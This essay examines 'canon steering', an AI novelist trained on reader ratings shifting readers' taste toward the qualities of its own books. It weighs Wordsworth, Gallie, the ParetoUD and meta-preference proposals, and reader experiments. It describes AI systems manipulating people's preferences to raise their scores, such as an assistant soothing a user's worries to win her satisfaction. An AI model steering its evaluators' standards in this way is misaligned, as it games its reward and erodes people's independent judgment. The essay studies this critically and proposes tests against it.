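William Wordsworth wrote in an essay printed with his *Poems* of 1815 that an author who is both great and original has to create the taste by which readers will enjoy the work. Critics had ignored or ridiculed his own poems for much of the previous seventeen years. He wanted readers to change their standard so that they would judge his kind of poem more favorably, which meets the definition of canon steering. Meeting that definition is therefore not enough reason to object to an AI that does the same.

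In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie imagined a sport in which teams play a game something like skittles, each in its own style. Spectators can judge the bowling by its speed, direction, height, swerve or spin, and the game has no points or official judges. Each team has loyal supporters and tries to win over uncommitted spectators through the quality of its play, helped by its supporters' loud cheering and persuasive talk. The team with the most supporters is in effect the champion, but the other teams' supporters still believe their own team plays best. The teams therefore compete over "the proper criteria" of championship as well as for the title.

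This is the depth-and-polish example with five qualities instead of two. A team of fast bowlers gains when spectators put more weight on speed, and Gallie finds nothing improper in that. He thought art and democracy are concepts of this kind, which people can dispute endlessly with respectable arguments that never settle the matter.

Gallie had to show that the teams are playing the same game, rather than two games, fast bowling and straight bowling, that share a name. He argued that each team developed its style by imitating and adapting an exemplar, a team or tradition that they all accept as showing how to play. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, defends this condition as the key to the theory, although other interpreters play it down. Gallie also required each side to know that others dispute its criteria and to have some appreciation of the others'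 criteria.

An AI novelist trained on human novels easily meets the condition about exemplars, because its style comes from books that its rivals also admire. But it is harder for readers to keep appreciating other criteria when one producer writes most of the books. Readers who weight polish at 0.8 are still taking part in a contest over excellence if they understand why others prize depth, but not if they have never come across a deep novel, even when nobody has lied to them.

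### Disclosing or removing the gain

One possible test is whether readers still accept the change when they know who benefits from it. In the *Preface* to the 1800 edition of *Lyrical Ballads*, Wordsworth wrote that he had been unwilling to defend his poems systematically because readers might suspect him of a "selfish and foolish hope" of arguing them into liking these particular poems.

Suppose the cover of the steering book states that its author writes highly polished novels and will get better ratings if readers accept the argument. If *w* then rises only to 0.4 instead of 0.8, the AI's later books score 6.0 and the rival's 6.4, so the AI no longer overtakes the rival. That would mean most of the original shift depended on readers not knowing about the author's stake. If *w* still rises to 0.8, the argument persuades readers even when they know about the stake.

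Readers may discount an interested party's argument too much, though, since it can still be good, as Wordsworth's was. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same paintings less after hearing that AI had made them, so when the author is an AI, a smaller shift might reflect dislike of AI rather than distrust of the author's motives. A publisher could separate the two by crediting the essay to a human novelist and disclosing that novelist's stake to only half of the readers.

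The test also misses tastes that people acquire by habit. Someone who came to love atmosphere by reading fifty atmospheric novels will probably still love it after learning who benefited from the change.

The developer could instead remove the gain by training an otherwise identical AI on a fixed standard. If only the AI trained on live ratings writes the steering book, the gain explains the difference. That result would be good evidence about what the training rewarded, but it would leave open whether readers were right to care more about polish. Many human artists would also fail this test, because few would argue as hard for a taste that left their own work unread.

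### Work that readers can reject

Wordsworth emphasizes the reader's effort in his account of creating taste. The Marginalian's *Wordsworth on Genius and the Creative Responsibility of Elevating Taste* (2018) quotes the passage from his 1815 essay in which he says that readers cannot make this kind of progress while someone carries them, like a prince on a litter. He says that the poet invigorates readers so that they can exert themselves, and that "to create taste is to call forth and bestow power".

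The steering book does fairly well by this standard because readers can argue with it or put it down. A preface that persuades readers just before they rate the same novel does worse because they have little time to think of a reply. A large number of similar books is harder to classify. Readers can reject any one of them, but they can't choose a deep novel instead if hardly anyone publishes one.

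Wordsworth's idea of power also suggests a test. Before and after people read the AI's books, researchers could show them pairs of unfamiliar novels and ask which is deeper, which is more polished and, separately, which they prefer. If readers have learned to notice finer differences in polish and can still recognize depth, their taste has changed and their ability has grown. Something like this happened when guitarists and listeners learned to tell good distortion from bad. But if readers can no longer tell a novel with a depth of 8 from one with a depth of 4, they have lost an ability they need to judge whether the change was a mistake. That would be a reason to distrust their new taste, whatever the right weight on polish is.

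Nora Ammann's 2024 paper on malleable values and AI alignment, *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change*, addresses the general question of which changes in values are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues cite it on the difficulty of specifying which influence is legitimate. They add that what an assistant should do for a person whose values change depends on the answer, which philosophers still debate. Their proposal tries to avoid the question by allowing only influence that is acceptable under every standard involved.

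### Outcomes that both standards prefer

The proposal is called *ParetoUD*, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of π when a single standard θ scores every step. A policy is therefore ruled out if it fails by any standard that the evaluator could come to hold. The developer then picks a *Pareto efficient* policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy scores at least as well by every standard and better by at least one.

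To apply this to fiction, we have to decide what would happen if the AI published nothing. Suppose readers would read the human rival's books instead. Assuming the steering book and the practice book score 1.5 by either standard, the totals over five books are as follows.

| Policy | Scored at w = 0.3 | Scored at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction (the rival's books) | 34 | 24 |
| Ordinary books | 27.5 | 40 |
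| Steering book first | 23.5 | 33.5 |
| Practice book first, raising depth to 8 | 34.7 | 36.7 |

Ordinary books and steering both fail because the rival's books score higher by the old standard. The practice book passes and scores higher than inaction by both standards, so ParetoUD selects it. Steering gains nothing from changing readers' minds because each column uses the same standard throughout. On these numbers, the test works very well because it separates the two ways of raising a score without anyone having to decide how much polish matters.

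Over four books, however, the practice book brings the total at w = 0.3 to only 26.4, against 27.2 for the rival, and inaction is the only policy in the table that passes. The same happens with Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist. Every exposure to conspiracy theories fails by his original preferences, so the AI may only do nothing. Each additional standard that people could come to hold adds a veto, even if only manipulation could produce that standard. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

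For an art form, a veto for the old standard is a serious drawback, since many early critics would have vetoed Wordsworth.

ParetoUD can also favor steering when it involves no loss by either standard. Suppose the AI can publish one of two manuscripts. One has a depth and polish of 7.2, so it scores 7.2 at either weight. The other has a depth of 6 and a polish of 10, so it scores 7.2 at w = 0.3 and 9.2 at w = 0.8. Both beat the rival by either standard. Even if only the more polished manuscript would move readers to w = 0.8, Pareto efficiency requires the AI to choose it.

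### What people want their taste to become

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, and propose to govern it with *meta-preferences*, which are limits on how a system may change a person. They describe five:

- *Inner coherence*: a person's passing wants, goals, identity and deeper values do not come into lasting conflict.
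- *Reflective endorsement*: the person approves of what happened when they look back on it.
- *Bounded influence*: the person's preferences stay close to where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the system does not make the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

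Reflective endorsement helps least against steering. Its formula measures a person's dissatisfaction by their final preferences, so it has the same weakness as final reward.

Asking people beforehand helps only if they can express views about the change itself. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that she will be more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health. She ends up happy with her diet, but her earlier self would have been horrified. Readers could similarly say in advance that they want their taste to change through wide reading but not through one author's campaign. The DR-MDP cannot directly represent such a wish, so Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it to let people's reward functions also score changes from one reward function to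 another.

Bounded influence does not depend on the final taste. Suppose readers would have stayed at w = 0.3 under the baseline, and the AI may never move them more than 0.1 from it. The steering book then becomes worthwhile at ten books instead of three. Kanwal and Tran also limit the sum over time of the gaps between readers' taste and the baseline. A lasting shift of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum with each book, so a fixed limit eventually rules out any permanent change in taste, including a good one.

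The result also depends heavily on the baseline. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. For fiction, the baseline might be a good human critic, who would also have changed readers' taste.

An AI would fail the test of inner coherence if it made readers crave polished novels while they still wanted to be people who read demanding ones. But it could pass by changing both desires. Epistemic integrity is a narrower test and easier to apply. It would rule out a preface that falsely claimed most people already prefer atmosphere, but it wouldn't settle how much atmosphere is worth.

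Kanwal and Tran don't consider their list the only correct one, and they leave the limits and the baseline for others to choose. None of these tests can show that a new taste is an improvement. The more usable ones concern how the change came about: whether readers knew about the author's stake, whether they had accurate information, and whether they could still read and appreciate other kinds of work. Even if a practice has no intended standard, its members have a reason to want these conditions, because they let readers change their minds again if the new taste turns out to be a mistake.

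### How readers judge AI prose

Experiments show that AI can also win readers over by meeting the standard they already have. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with writers from leading US creative writing programs. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The 28 expert writers and 516 general readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them, making 10,920 judgments.

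The researchers first prompted three models from 2024 with instructions and sample passages. They then *fine-tuned* one of them, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows the odds of readers choosing the AI passage over the human one, so a number above 1 means readers favored the AI passage.

| Readers | Quality, prompted AI | Quality, fine-tuned AI | Style, prompted AI | Style, fine-tuned AI |
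|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.13 | 1.87 | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers | 1.82 | 5.42 | 1.06 | 16.65 |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the experts' reversal in percentages. By majority vote, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the researchers had only prompted the AI, and the AI passage in 62.2% after fine-tuning. Both papers appear to use the same expert judgments, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

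The experts changed their verdict because the prose had changed. Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés and other habits that had put them off, and a leading detector flagged 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%. Nothing in the design encouraged the experts to lower their standard. Improving the prose is the honest way to raise a score, and fine-tuning did this at least in short passages, though the models were imitating styles that human authors had already established. Gallie's teams also begin by imitating an exemplar, but they must adapt its way of playing to new circumstances.

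The difference between experts and general readers suggests that fiction has several standards. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five sets of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They assumed that each reader adds up a story's qualities using personal weights, as in the depth-and-polish example. They trained a separate model for each reader to predict that reader's choices from 17 features of the text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in mood.

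The readers fell into two main groups. One, mostly non-experts, cared more about readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed and the emotional course of the story. A model that allowed for interactions between features predicted choices better than a simple weighted one, so a single number like *w* only roughly summarizes anyone's taste.

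If two groups of readers already weigh qualities differently, an author can gain without changing anyone's taste. Suppose experts give polish a weight of 0.3, other readers give it 0.8, and only experts choose the winner of a prize. The AI's books score 5.5 and the rival's score 6.8. If the organizers give the public half the vote, the average weight rises to 0.55 and the AI leads by 6.75 to 5.8. An AI could influence which books enter a canon by arguing that more readers deserve a say. That argument may well be right, and a test that looks only for changes in individual taste would miss its effect.

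### When writers move the standard

People also revise their idea of excellence when they start losing. A few weeks after the comparisons, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the expert writers. Before the interviews, they sent each writer examples in which a judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and examples in which the writer had preferred an AI passage to a fellow writer's.

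Several of the writers responded by valuing literature less for how a text reads and more for process, intention and human experience. One distinguished writing for money from writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", and said AI eliminates the latter. Another expected more demand for fiction drawn from the author's own life, because ChatGPT has no life to draw on. A third worried that in their earlier judgments they had looked mainly for readability and passed over more unusual work.

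A new criterion of this kind can restore a lost lead. Suppose readers have moved to w = 0.8, so the AI scores 8.0 and the human rival 4.8. Readers then decide to give a share *v* of the score to human intention, on which the rival gets 10 and the AI gets 0. The scores become

AI: 8.0 · (1 − v)

rival: 4.8 · (1 − v) + 10v

The rival overtakes the AI once *v* passes about 0.24, although neither of them writes any differently.

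The writers stand to gain from such a change, and its timing looks convenient. They also gave reasons for it, which readers can assess knowing who gave them. Some may have valued process all along and never needed to say so while only people could write well. The writers were interviewed after they learned the results, so the interviews can't show how much each of them valued process before.

A standard that rewards human intention is also hard to apply to unlabeled work. Chen and colleagues analyzed a 2024 online test in which people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI, then named a favorite. Among the 9,152 people who had judged their own favorite, those who chose a given picture as their favorite were 22.1 percentage points more likely than the others to judge it human-made. This held for both AI and human pictures. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47%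 chose an AI picture as their favorite, and many of them believed a person had made it.

They found the same pattern in an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who had written them. Each extra point on a seven-point scale went with an 11.5-percentage-point increase in the chance of guessing "human". People may take their enjoyment as a sign of a human author, or suspecting a human author may increase their enjoyment. Either way, without reliable labels, readers who try to reward human intention may end up rewarding whatever they already like.

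### Whether exposure changes the standard

None of these experiments isolates the effect of reading AI work on how people judge later work, which is the effect that matters most for canon steering. They compare texts or pictures that people saw over a short period. The writers who changed their views in the interviews did so after learning who had written the passages, so their response is not evidence of what exposure alone does.

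Indirect evidence suggests that such an effect is possible. Kanwal and Tran review psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A reader with no firm view about atmosphere might similarly develop a taste for it by repeatedly choosing atmospheric books. Kanwal and Tran also cite a finding that AI tools improved individual creative work but made the results less diverse overall, and they connect this with changes in shared standards. But people can produce a narrower range of work without changing their minds about what is good.

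A direct experiment would randomly assign people to read mainly AI novels or mainly human ones for several months. Both groups would score the same unfamiliar, unlabeled passages before and after, so that differences between passages could not explain a change in scores. A third group would need to read human novels as similar to one another as the AI novels are. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether a shift came from AI prose in particular or from months of reading one kind of book.
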